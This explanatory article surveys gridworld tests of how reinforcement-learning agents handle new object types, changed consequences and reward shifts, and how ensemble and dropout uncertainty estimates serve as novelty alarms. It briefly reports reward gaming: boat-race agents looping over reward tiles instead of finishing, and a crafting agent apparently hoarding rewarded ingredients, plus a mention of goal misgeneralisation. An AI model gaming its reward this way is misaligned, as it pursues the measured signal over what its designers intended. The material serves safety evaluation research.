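# How reinforcement-learning agents respond to new object types and changed rewards in gridworld tests

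## What do these gridworld tests measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, collects numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. A gridworld is one of the simplest such environments, a simulated board of cells where the agent moves around and encounters objects. Leike, Martic and colleagues compare it to a chessboard in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). At each step, their agent moves one cell up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way.

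In these tests, a researcher trains an agent on one version of the board until it performs well, then changes something and records what happens. The difference between the situations in training and those afterwards is called a distribution shift, and an input unlike any in training is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Small boards suit these tests because the researcher knows exactly what changed. Leike and colleagues propose them as a minimal safety check, arguing that an algorithm that fails on such a simple board is unlikely to behave safely in harder environments. Passing is much weaker evidence of how an algorithm will behave in those environments.

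### States, rewards and values

Formally, a gridworld is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the possible arrangements of the board), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and action, and a reward function that gives the payment. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

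G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The agent cannot know this sum in advance, so it learns an estimate. The value function, or Q-function, written Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the classic rule for improving it, Q-learning:

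Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The error in brackets is the reward just received, plus the best value the agent expects from the next state s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update.

A small hypothetical grid illustrates the rule. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +10, and there is no discounting. One route to the goal takes four steps and another takes eight, so the short route returns 10 − 4 = 6 and the long route returns 10 − 8 = 2. Q-learning estimates these values backwards from the goal. The step into the goal is worth 10 − 1 = 9, the step before it is worth 9 − 1 = 8, and so on down to 6 for the first step of the short route. The trained agent takes the short route because 6 is greater than 2.

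Now the researcher puts a tile of a kind the agent has never met on the short route. The detour avoids it. If the tile is harmless, the detour throws away 4 points; if crossing it costs more than 4, the detour is the better choice. Nothing in training could have told the agent which. (The published boards have much the same reward structure: Leike and colleagues charge 1 per step and pay 50 at the goal.)

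On all but tiny boards, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. Two algorithms recur in this literature. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate action values and takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out well more probable. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023), which describes the widely used MiniGrid library, uses a PPO agent with an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates value.

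A network outputs a number for every input it can read, even one unlike anything in training, and nothing in the output marks the input as unfamiliar. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) describes a resulting failure in a navigation task. When every leftward move was deleted from the training data, an existing method overestimated the value of the actions it had no data on and reached neither of its two targets. That test removed moves from the data rather than adding anything new to the board, but the same kind of error could occur when an unfamiliar tile appears.

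### How the board reaches the network

A network takes in numbers, so someone has to decide how to represent a wall or a key as a number. This implementation choice has a large effect on what "unfamiliar" can mean.

Sedlmeier and colleagues give their network a 12-by-4 board as three binary grids of that size, one each for the agent, the goal and the walls. Each grid marks the cells that contain its type of object. MiniGrid, which the Farama Foundation maintains, instead represents each cell as a triple of integer codes for object type, colour and door state, according to the foundation's *Dist Shift* page. The object codes listed in the foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* include 2 for a wall, 5 for a key, 8 for the goal and 9 for lava. The colour code for grey is 5, so a grey wall is [2, 5, 0]. An optional wrapper, documented on the foundation's *Action Bonus* page, encodes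 the same wall as twenty bits: eleven for object type, six for colour and three for door state. Another wrapper replaces these codes with coloured pixels.

Suppose an object of a new type appears. With binary planes, the network can't detect the object unless the researcher reserved an empty plane for it before training. That plane contains only zeros during training, so the ordinary learning signal never corrects the weights attached to it. When the object first appears, those weights raise or lower the value estimates more or less at random. With integer codes, the new object might get the number 11, which the network processes as a number slightly larger than 10. The existing codes already put deadly lava (9) next to the goal (8). With pixels, a green object of a new type may look much like the green goal square.

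These differences follow from the encodings and are not experimental findings, but they mean that the same change can alter the agent's input a lot under one encoding and only slightly under another. The agent's field of view also matters, because MiniGrid by default shows the agent only a 7-by-7 window of cells, and an object outside that window cannot affect its choice.

### Four kinds of change

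Researchers use "novelty" and "out-of-distribution" for rather different alterations, and a result for one of them need not hold for another.

A new object type is a kind of object that never appeared in training, like the tile in the illustrative grid. This differs from a familiar object in a new place. Leike and colleagues test for distribution shift by moving the bridge across a lake of lava by one cell, and Sedlmeier and colleagues shift the areas in which the agent and the goal appear. Both tests only rearrange familiar objects.

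With a changed consequence, a familiar object looks the same but behaves differently. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit that alters MiniGrid boards partway through training, gives the example of a yellow key that stops opening the door while a blue key starts to. The agent cannot foresee such a change and, as *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out, has to experience it. A warning system that examines only the board therefore has no evidence of the change until the agent has tried the key.

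A reward shift is a change in how much reward the same event earns. The agent can't see this in advance either, and it may not need to change its behaviour in response. If the goal in the illustrative grid gives 4 instead of 10, the short route returns 0 and the detour −4. Every value estimate is now wrong by 6, but the short route is still better. If the goal still gives 10 but a cell on the detour that used to give nothing now gives 5, the detour returns 7, and an agent that keeps taking the short route earns one point less each time than it could. Balloch and colleagues leave reward changes out of their toolkit.

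A single change can fit more than one category. In *Efficient Adaptation*, lava at first gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, and later becomes safe to walk on, which is both a changed consequence and a reward shift. In the 2022 account by Balloch and colleagues, lava ends the episode with no reward, so making it harmless is only a changed consequence.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formal framework that covers all of these tests, the contextual Markov decision process. A parameter called the context sets the starting states, transitions, observations and rewards of one version of the environment, and stays constant within an episode. Researchers train the agent on one set of contexts and test it on another. Moving an object changes the starting state, a key that stops working changes the transitions, and a reward shift changes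 the reward function. A new object type can change the observations, transitions and rewards together, so it is the hardest of the four changes to reason about and perhaps the hardest to test cleanly.

### Noticing, acting safely, recovering

Gridworld tests can check whether an agent detects a change, acts safely after it, and recovers from it. Each of these needs its own measurement, because an agent that succeeds at one may fail at the others.

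To measure detection, the researcher needs some signal from the agent and a record of which situations were actually unfamiliar. Sedlmeier and colleagues collect such a signal, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions, so an agent could register high uncertainty about a tile and still step onto it.

Safe action concerns what the agent does immediately, before any further learning. Jeen calls this the zero-shot setting, meaning the agent gets no practice attempts. An agent can pass without detecting any change. Leike and colleagues mention a policy that stays as far as possible from the lava in training, and that distance alone might well let the agent survive a one-cell shift. An agent can also keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

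A common score in this setting is the generalisation gap, the average return on the training versions minus the average return on the test versions. The survey warns against relying on it alone. An agent that moves at random is likely to have a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly on both.

Recovery, or adaptation, means that an agent regains its performance through further learning after the change. Researchers track the fall in the agent's return and time how long it takes to rise again. This curve does not show how much harm the agent's mistakes would cause outside a simulation, where it cannot step into lava a few hundred times while learning a better policy. Some changes also leave the curve unaffected. In an example from Balloch and colleagues, a door stops needing a key, but an agent that never explores may keep fetching the key forever with no drop in its return. According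 to the survey, good performance immediately after the change may trade off against good continued learning, so the choice between them depends on the application.

### Uncertainty and alarms

Most proposals for detection start by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more data does not remove it. One of Leike and colleagues' boards has a cell that freezes the agent with a probability of 50%. After ten thousand visits, an agent can know that probability and still be unable to predict whether the next visit will freeze it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more experience could reduce it. It should rise when the agent encounters something new, such as the strange tile in the illustrative grid.

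An ensemble is the most direct way to estimate it. The researcher trains several networks separately on the same task, starting from different random weights. Where they had plenty of data they should agree; elsewhere nothing holds them together. With K networks, the usual measure is the variance of their estimates:

U(s, a) = (1/K) Σ (Qₖ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²

In the illustrative grid, again with invented numbers, four networks might estimate the short route's value on the familiar board at 6.1, 5.9, 6.0 and 6.0, a variance of 0.005. With the strange tile in view, their estimates might be 9, 1, 6 and −4, a variance of 24.5. Despite this disagreement, the average is 3, still above the detour's value of 2, so an agent that acts on the average crosses the tile anyway.

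Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so Sedlmeier and colleagues use ten output layers on a shared body. Monte Carlo dropout needs only a single network. Dropout switches off random units during training and is a common way to reduce overfitting. The Monte Carlo version keeps dropout on after training, passes the same input through the network many times (40 or 80 in their experiments), and computes the variance of the outputs.

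Both methods produce a number, and an alarm goes off when that number exceeds a threshold. Sedlmeier and colleagues set the threshold at the average uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation. If those uncertainties followed a bell curve, about 16% of familiar situations would trigger false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the real changes.

The F1 score summarises how well an alarm does. It is the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), of precision (the share of alarms that were justified) and recall (the share of unfamiliar situations that set off an alarm), so a low value of either lowers the score. Suppose an alarm fires in 80 of 100 unfamiliar situations and in 20 of 100 familiar ones. Precision and recall are both 0.8, and so is F1. If there are 10,000 familiar situations instead of 100, the same alarm produces 2,000 false alarms. Precision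 falls to about 4% and F1 to about 0.07, though the alarm has not changed. An F1 score from a balanced test therefore overstates how well an alarm will do where unfamiliar situations are rare.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold or on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Using the most common measure of epistemic uncertainty, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, report 0.860 for an ensemble and 0.829 for Monte Carlo dropout on a standard pair of image collections. Their networks only classify images, so these figures are little evidence about agents that act. However, their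 caution that AUROC reflects both the quality of the uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test also applies to agents. A high AUROC on a board with displaced lava is no evidence that the same detector would respond to a new type of object.

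## How do benchmarks introduce something new after training?

### A bridge that moves by one cell

The lava task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* has the simplest design. The agent trains on one board and is tested on another, with no learning in between. It has to cross the lava by a bridge to reach a goal cell, and Leike and colleagues randomly move the bridge up or down for the test.

Every board in the suite has two scoring rules: a reward function, which the agent learns from, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers wanted. On a boat-race board, the agent earns 3 for each arrow tile it enters in the right direction, while the hidden function measures progress around the track. The trained agents went back and forth over the arrows instead of finishing the race. In the lava task the two functions are identical, so when the agent does worse there,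 a badly written reward can't be the cause.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, Rainbow (an extension of DQN) and A2C (which, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly), for a million steps each on the training board. They discarded the worst quarter of their 20 runs. On the test board, Rainbow averaged a return of −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Each step subtracts 1 from the return and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an agent that walks into a wall until time runs out scores −100, while one that reaches the goal in ten steps scores 40. Some agents spent the whole episode bumping into the same wall, and others ran straight at the lava.

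This test moves a familiar object, lava, to a new position. The agent's input is a matrix with a number for every cell, so the shifted lava still appeared under its usual code. But the agents had no reason to attend to it, because the lava had stayed in one place for a million training steps and a network can master such a board by learning a fixed path. Leike and colleagues deliberately used a single training layout, since an agent trained on many layouts would have needed little generalisation to handle one more. The 2017 scores therefore show how two algorithms of that time coped with a small rearrangement after very narrow training. They are not evidence about how agents respond to unknown objects, and the test doesn't measure whether the agents registered the change.

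### Swapped keys and harmless lava

Researchers can alter more in MiniGrid, and its default rules are simple. A key opens doors of the same colour. Each forward command moves the agent one cell, and an action takes effect the first time the agent issues it. The program rebuilds the board at the start of every episode, which is a convenient time for researchers to make changes.

NovGrid, the toolkit by Balloch and colleagues, introduces the change when the board is built. It is a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment that can intercept what the environment does. The researcher gives the wrapper an episode number. MiniGrid's own routine builds the board before that episode, and a substitute routine builds it with altered pieces or rules from then on. Training continues without a pause, and the agent is not told when the change will come or that it has happened.

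In NovGrid, the number of actions, the size of the input and the reward for reaching the goal stay the same after the change. The agent's score then depends only on the new board, so it can forget the old one completely without lowering its score. In continual learning, a neighbouring field, researchers also keep testing the agent on its earlier tasks.

After the key swap, the agent collects the yellow key as usual, but the door stays shut. Only reaching the goal earns a reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which step of the routine has stopped working, and the agent has to find the blue key by trial and error. Balloch and colleagues ran this test with a PPO agent on a 6-by-6 board with two keys and one door, making the swap after 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes. The agent's reward fell to about 0.05, where a random agent earns 0, and took roughly 300,000 more steps to settle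 at about 0.8, below its earlier level. This agent could adapt only by continuing to train, so the result is a baseline for 2022 rather than a limit on what learning agents can do.

When lava becomes harmless, the agent's old behaviour still works, as it does when the door stops needing a key. A shorter route to the goal may open up, but an agent that keeps avoiding lava never finds it, so the change can go unnoticed indefinitely. *Efficient Adaptation* also includes the reverse test, which uses the same maze but makes lava safe at first and harmful later. An agent whose usual route crosses the lava meets this change almost at once.

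Balloch and colleagues classify changes along three dimensions:

- Objects or actions. An object change adds, removes or alters something on the board. An action change alters what the agent's own commands do, for example when "forward" starts to move it two cells.
- Single properties or relations. Whether a door is locked is a property of that door. Which key opens it is a relation between a door and a key.
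- Effect on the available solutions. A barrier makes the best solution longer, as when a door starts to need two keys. A shortcut makes it shorter. A delta leaves it as good as it was, though the agent may have to do something different.

The swapped key and harmless lava are both object changes to a relation, but the first is a delta and the second is a shortcut. The last dimension depends on the direction of the change, so unlocking a door creates a shortcut and locking the same door creates a barrier. NovGrid's eleven ready-made changes fill all twelve cells of the scheme because the door lock counts twice. The scheme does not yet distinguish changing one door from changing every door, although Balloch and colleagues expect agents to react differently to the two.

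None of the eleven changes adds a new type of object. They move the goal, alter doors, keys and lava, or redefine actions. The ontology allows new classes of object, and a researcher could write a substitute board that contains one. But a good score on the ready-made set is evidence only that an agent can handle familiar objects and actions with new effects or, in one case, a familiar object in a new place, not that it can handle new types of object.

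### Crafting tasks with unfamiliar objects

*NovelGridworlds* (Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that came out a year before NovGrid, does include unfamiliar objects. Its four tasks are loosely modelled on the video game Minecraft. The agent moves around a board, ten cells wide by default, breaks objects to collect materials, and turns those materials into a bow or a pogo stick. In the easiest task, it picks up three sticks and three strings and takes them to a crafting table.

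In the hardest task, the agent makes a pogo stick through a chain of recipes. One log makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks. Five planks and a stick make a tree tap, which the agent places in a tree to extract rubber. The pogo stick takes four sticks, two planks and one rubber. The agent needs eleven planks in all, so it has to break three logs. A change can therefore affect this task in more ways than one where the agent only walks to a goal. For instance, if each broken log yields two logs instead of one, the agent only needs to break two.

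That doubling is one of twelve changes in the benchmark. Goel and colleagues sort the changes by whether they affect objects, the attributes of existing items, or actions, and separately by whether they help, hinder or make no difference. Several introduce a new object type. A fence encloses items the agent needs, so the agent has to break through it. An axe doubles the yield of anything the agent breaks with it. Arrows and springs have no use, which tests whether an agent can leave an unfamiliar object alone. Another change turns the outer wall into a "fire-wall" that kills an agent that goes near it.

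The tests cover only part of the design. Goel and colleagues tested a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions from a written description of the rules, on the fence, the axe and the useless objects. It detected all of them. Fences raised the planner's costs by between 16% and 82%, depending on the task. The axe barely reduced them, partly because the planner never picked it up in some episodes. The reinforcement-learning agent, trained with PPO, faced only three changes, all in the easiest bow task. Its success rate was 92% before the changes. After further training under each change, it was 80% with shuffled action effects, 29% with doubled yields and 0% with the fire-wall.

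The 29% is odd because doubled yields ought to help. The agent's total reward did rise, so measuring only the return would have shown an improvement. But the agent received a reward of 10 for each ingredient collected and 50 for finishing, and Goel and colleagues suggest that it may have hoarded ingredients instead of making the bow. The shuffled-action results also need a caveat, because some shuffles may have swapped only two of the five actions. Performance dipped considerably in the trials where every action changed.

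Goel and colleagues write that they did not test new objects on the learning agent, because adding an item to a symbolic input is particularly hard. Yet they classify the fire-wall as both an object change and an attribute change. The agent sensed the board through eight beams that returned distances to objects, and they do not report whether the fire-wall had a separate entry in that input. If it used the entry for ordinary walls, the agent received the same signal as before, but the consequence was now deadly. The 0% is hard to interpret without knowing which input the agent received.

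The follow-up, *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), addresses this problem with software that can widen the agent's input when a new kind of entity appears. The sensor produces eight numbers for each kind, so adding a fence to an environment with 15 kinds would increase the input from 120 numbers to 128. The list of actions can grow in the same way. The agent keeps the weights it has learned and continues training with the larger network.

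Widening the input guarantees that a fence will not look like a wall. It also handles part of the agent's task, because the researchers' software has already classified the fence as a new kind of object and set aside inputs for it. NovGrid keeps the input size fixed, so its agents don't get this help. Recovery in NovelGym is therefore evidence that an agent can learn to deal with a new object, but much weaker evidence that it would have recognised the object as new.

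Goel and colleagues describe six kinds of transformation, which affect the layout, the entities, the recipes, the actions, the transitions or the costs, and a researcher can combine them. They tested five changes on a pogo-stick task:

- Axe: trees no longer break unless the agent uses an axe.
- Chest: a chest appears that contains every ingredient the agent needs.
- Trader: the agent can trade only with one empty cell between itself and the trader.
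- Fence: fences surround all the oak logs.
- Fire: the crafting table is on fire, and the agent has to fetch a bucket of water before using it.

The trader test changes only a consequence, because the trader was already present during training. The other four tests add an unfamiliar object, and most also introduce a new rule for a familiar one. Combining the two changes may make these tests more lifelike, but it makes their results harder to interpret. An agent that fails the axe test may have been confused by the axe, or it may have kept hitting trees that no longer break.

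The protocol has four phases: training on the original board, the change, a period of further learning, and a final evaluation. The researchers also score the trained agent on the changed board before it learns further, which separates its immediate behaviour from its recovery. For the plain PPO agent, the fence cut the success rate from 100% to zero, and the agent needed about 700,000 more steps to get back to 92%. The chest barely changed its success rate, and the average time to finish the task changed by only about three steps after 24,000 steps of extra training. A chest full of ready ingredients should save far more steps than that, so the agent seems mostly to have kept to its old routine.

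Goel and colleagues also tested hybrid agents, which follow a plan and begin to learn only when a planned action fails. The chest makes no action fail, so these agents never reacted to it, and Goel and colleagues left their chest results blank. They justify this by treating novelty as relative to the agent, so that something is novel if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. One might still expect an unopened chest to count under this definition. Without those results, the benchmark does not score the hybrid agents for overlooking a useful object.

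### Five places where a shift can enter

These benchmarks classify changes in different ways, which makes their results hard to line up. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a common scheme based on a single step of interaction. The environment is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and pays a reward r. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

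p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The bar means "given", so p(o | s) is the probability of an observation given the state. Each factor corresponds to a component that can change:

- The initial-state distribution determines how the board looks at the start of an episode.
- The observation mechanism turns the state into the agent's input. Sensor noise or a moved camera would change it.
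- The policy implementation turns the trained policy into actual choices. Running the same network at lower numerical precision could change it.
- The transition dynamics determine what follows from an action.
- The reward mechanism determines what each transition pays.

The initial state is the only state that counts as a separate component, because every later state follows from the previous transition. A shift occurs when the rule behind one of the five components changes. Obstacles that move one cell at every step keep changing the board, but this is not a shift because their rule stays the same. If they start to move two cells, the transition dynamics have shifted. Ordinary learning also changes what the agent does and sees, but Wibowo and colleagues do not count that as a shift.

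They add a second question, about timing. In what they call the OOD regime, the change falls between training and evaluation. In the non-stationary regime it comes during ongoing interaction, and a combined regime has both. A claim of robustness should then name the component and the regime, because an agent that copes with one combination may fail on another. (In their own gridworld experiments, no algorithm did best on all five components.)

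Most of the tests in the four benchmarks above fit easily into the categories defined by Wibowo and colleagues, who do not classify these benchmarks themselves. They treat a layout fixed at reset as part of the initial state, and they include a study that relocates hazardous cells in that category. The moved bridge is therefore an initial-state shift in the OOD regime. The swapped key and the harmless lava are shifts in transition dynamics in the non-stationary regime, with a reward shift too where lava used to carry a one-point penalty. Doubled yields and the trader's new distance rule are also shifts in transition dynamics. NovelGym's protocol probably falls in the combined regime, since Wibowo and colleagues use that label for a study that tests an agent first without further training and then with it.

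New object types fit the taxonomy less well. A fence is on the board when the episode starts, so it counts as an initial-state shift, just like a bridge that has moved by one cell. If the researchers also wrote new rules for the fence, the transition dynamics have changed too, though only in states that never came up before. A widened input changes the observation mechanism. A new action doesn't clearly fit any category, because the formula compares two situations using the same variables. The taxonomy classifies changes by where they enter the interaction, which is what readers of these studies need for most purposes. It doesn't cover whether the agent has met that kind of object before, so anyone comparing tests of new objects has to check that separately.

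The component that changes also doesn't determine whether the agent can detect the change before it moves. Wibowo and colleagues give an example with two starting positions. Before the shift, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Afterwards, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera is mirrored. The picture of the left side still appears in 70% of episodes, so the first observations alone don't reveal either change, and the agent may discover both changes only when it moves.

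The table lists the four benchmarks, with a separate column for visibility. "Contact" here means the agent's first interaction with the altered object or rule.

| Benchmark | What changes | Visible before contact? | Does learning continue? | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava task, Leike and colleagues | Position of familiar lava | Yes | No | Return on the test board |
| NovGrid, Balloch and colleagues | Effects of familiar objects and actions; in one case the goal's position | Usually not, though a moved goal is | Yes | Performance just after the change and after one episode; speed and final level of recovery |
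| NovelGridworlds, Goel and colleagues | New objects, item yields, action effects | New objects, if the input has an entry for them; new yields and effects, no | Yes | Planner: detection, relative cost, steps. PPO agent: return and success rate |
| NovelGym, Goel and colleagues | New objects, usually with new rules; trading distance | New objects, through a widened input; new rules, no | Yes, after a first test without learning | Success rate before and after, immediate drop, time to adapt, time to finish the task |

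## Does an agent's uncertainty rise when it meets something unfamiliar?

Uncertainty alarms rely on the idea that a network's uncertainty should rise as inputs get further from its training data. Sedlmeier and colleagues trace this idea to the 1990s, when Bishop conjectured it and Qazaz showed that, for multi-layer neural networks and some simpler regression models, epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data.

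But the networks in an ensemble will not necessarily disagree about unfamiliar boards. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes an extreme case in which the environment has never given a reward. Every network may then learn to predict zero for all states, and so agree with the others even about states that none of them has data on.

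### An input that was always zero

When the board reaches the network as one plane per object type, it is possible to calculate how much disagreement a new object should cause. Take a value model simple enough to work through by hand. It has four inputs, each of which is 1 if an object of that type lies on the agent's route and 0 if not:

Q = b + w₁·key + w₂·door + w₃·lava + w₄·new

The constant b is the value of an empty route. The researcher has reserved the fourth input for an object that does not appear in training. Each learning update changes a weight in proportion to its input:

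change in wⱼ = α × error × xⱼ

Since x₄ is always 0, w₄ never changes, however large the error is. After a million updates, w₄ still has its random starting value, while training has brought the other weights to about the same values in every network.

Suppose ten such networks start with random weights drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1. They agree on familiar routes. When the new object appears, each network adds its own leftover w₄ to its estimate, so the ten estimates now differ with a variance of about 0.1², or 0.01, and disagreement rises as it should.

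The rise in variance may still be too small to trigger an alarm. The 0.01 increase depends on how the researcher initialised the weights, not on how dangerous the object is. In a grid where each step carries a penalty of 1, it corresponds to a standard deviation of only a tenth of a step. Real networks also disagree a little on familiar boards. If that ordinary variance averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.015, an alarm set one standard deviation above the mean goes off at 0.035. The new object would raise the variance on a typical board from 0.02 to 0.03, which is below that threshold.

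Weight decay makes matters worse. This common training technique shrinks every weight slightly at each update to prevent overfitting. The data keep pulling the useful weights back up, but nothing pulls w₄ back. If each update multiplies it by (1 − 0.00001), then after a million updates a typical starting value of 0.1 has become

0.1 × (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1 × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000045

The variance falls from 0.01 to about 0.00000000002. After 100,000 updates it would have been about 0.0014. So the longer these networks train, the more closely their outputs agree for an object that never appeared in their training.

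Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in networks that classify handwritten digits, in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. The corner pixels of those images are always black, so their inputs are always zero. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights drove the weights on these pixels close to zero. Without the penalty, these weights stay at their initial values, which are also small under most initialisation schemes.

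Izmailov and colleagues were interested in accuracy, which benefits when a network ignores the corners of an image, because the network can still read the digit if noise appears there. They explain the robustness of ensembles in the same way, since an ensemble averages several networks that all ignore the corners. But ignoring an input is a defect when disagreement between networks is meant to signal something unfamiliar, because a change in that input cannot make them disagree. The experiments used images rather than agents, but the argument concerns only the weights on a constant input, so it should also hold for a gridworld plane that stays empty during training.

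A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so it can avoid the corner-pixel problem because those weights are trained elsewhere in the image. It still has a problem with the empty plane, because each plane has its own weights and a plane that is zero at every position gives them nothing to train on.

Familiar objects can cause the same difficulty if they have always appeared together. Suppose keys and doors appeared only together on the training routes. The data then determine only the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, and the difference between the weights stays at its random initial value. On a route with a key and no door, the ten networks' predictions have a variance of about 0.005 (again without weight decay), though all of them were trained on thousands of keys. Izmailov and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any linear combination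 of inputs that is constant in training.

An object with no plane is a harder problem, because its cell looks empty and every network gives the estimate it would give for bare floor. Adding networks or improving the uncertainty formula cannot help.

### Adding a fixed random network

Osband and colleagues propose a simple remedy for the lack of disagreement. They pair each trainable network fₖ with a second network pₖ, the prior, which has random weights that never change. The estimate is the sum of the two:

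Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + pₖ(s, a)

Training adjusts the trainable part, fₖ, until the sum of fₖ and the prior fits the data. Suppose the right weight for lava is −2. A network whose prior gives lava +0.3 learns −2.3 in its trainable part, and one whose prior gives it −0.5 learns −1.5. Both sums are −2, so the two networks agree about lava.

The trainable parts learn nothing from the input that was always zero, and weight decay shrinks their weights on it toward zero, leaving only the priors. If one prior has a weight of +0.4 on that input and the other has −0.7, the two networks still differ by 1.1 after any number of updates. With prior weights of standard deviation 0.5, ten networks would disagree about the new object with a variance of about 0.25. The researcher can raise or lower this variance by rescaling the priors.

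For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues show that this procedure (with suitable noise added to the training data) gives exactly the Bayesian answer. Izmailov and colleagues show that, in the Bayesian answer, an input outside the range of the data leaves the average prediction unchanged but increases the uncertainty. That increase can serve as an alarm, but an agent acting on the average prediction would treat the new object as if it weren't there, so the increase helps only if something else responds to it.

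*The Neural Testbed* (2021) offers some independent support. The benchmark compares methods by how well they predict several outcomes jointly, and adding random priors was crucial for improving on plain ensembles. However, the priors in that comparison came from the same random process that generated the data. A researcher working with a real gridworld has no such process and must guess a suitable scale for the priors.

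A prior helps less when the network receives pixels and the new object looks much like the green goal square, because the correction that the trainable part learned for the goal will partly carry over to the new object and cancel the prior there too. A prior network also cannot detect an object that has no plane in the input, because it receives the same input as the trainable network.

Osband and colleagues also give a reason to distrust Monte Carlo dropout as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink as evidence accumulates. They prove that the spread of its outputs would be the same whether the network was trained on one copy of the data or a thousand, so the spread need not shrink with more evidence. A later variant, concrete dropout, learns from the data how often to switch units off, which might be expected to fix the problem.

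### Tests with the start and goal moved

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) compared these methods in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a 12-by-4 grid with a wall between its left and right halves. During training, the agent started in the left half and had to reach a goal in the right half. For the test, they swapped the start and goal sides. They tested snapshots of the agent from across 10,000 training episodes and averaged the results over 30 runs.

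Each of the ten output layers, or heads, in the ensembles received a different random part of the data through a bootstrap procedure, which helps keep the heads from becoming identical. Throughout training, the heads disagreed more on the swapped board than on the familiar one, and their disagreement on the familiar board fell as the agent gained experience. A random prior widened the gap in disagreement between the two boards.

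Neither form of dropout gave reliable uncertainty estimates. Early in training, the estimates were sometimes higher on the swapped board than on the familiar one, but later they were lower. Uncertainty on the familiar board sometimes even rose as training went on. The result for ordinary dropout fits the argument by Osband and colleagues. Sedlmeier and colleagues had expected concrete dropout to do better, but it did not.

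The 2020 study used a board of the same size with two rooms and two hallways between them. In training, the agent started in one of the five leftmost columns and the goal was in one of the five rightmost. Each new configuration moved the starting area one column to the right and the goal area one column to the left, until the two areas had swapped places in the seventh. Sedlmeier and colleagues raised an alarm when the uncertainty of the chosen action exceeded the training mean plus one standard deviation, and calculated F1 scores for the first five shifted configurations.

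With ten bootstrap heads, F1 ranged from 0.674 on the smallest shift to 0.958 on the fifth. With concrete dropout, it ranged from 0.020 to 0.738, with no apparent relation to the size of the shift. The second task was a simulated rocket landing in which the landing pad was moved. The best ensemble score on this task was 0.903, while dropout scored between 0.280 and 0.484.

The increase from 0.674 to 0.958 partly reflects how the study labels its cases. It counts every state from a shifted configuration as unfamiliar. But in the first shifted configuration, four of the five possible goal columns were also goal columns in training, and the agent's new starting column was one it had to cross in training. Many of the states labeled unfamiliar were therefore not new, and a good detector would score lower for not flagging them. By the fifth configuration, every goal column was new.

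The lowest ensemble score is also less impressive than it looks. If half of the states count as unfamiliar, a detector that flags every state has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. For the same detector to reach 0.958, there would have to be more than eleven unfamiliar states for every familiar one. This is possible because a lost agent can produce very long episodes, but the high score is still much better evidence than the low one.

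As the configurations became less like those in training, the members of an ensemble with a prior disagreed more and the agent's return fell. Dropout showed no such pattern. Its uncertainty dropped sharply between the second and third configurations, even though the return also fell.

Both studies changed only the positions of the start and the goal, and neither added a new type of object. The agents' input had no plane for one, so a fire or a key would have appeared there as bare floor.

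The position tests may partly resemble a test with a new object. The networks were fully connected, so each cell of each plane had its own weights. In the fifth configuration, the goal appeared in cells of the goal plane that had contained only zeros throughout training, much as a new object would appear on a reserved plane. The ensembles disagreed more in that configuration. But the goal had also disappeared from all the cells it used to occupy, and a new object added while the usual goal stays in place changes less of the input. Such an object would probably raise disagreement less, though how much less is unclear.

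### Changed physics and corrupted images

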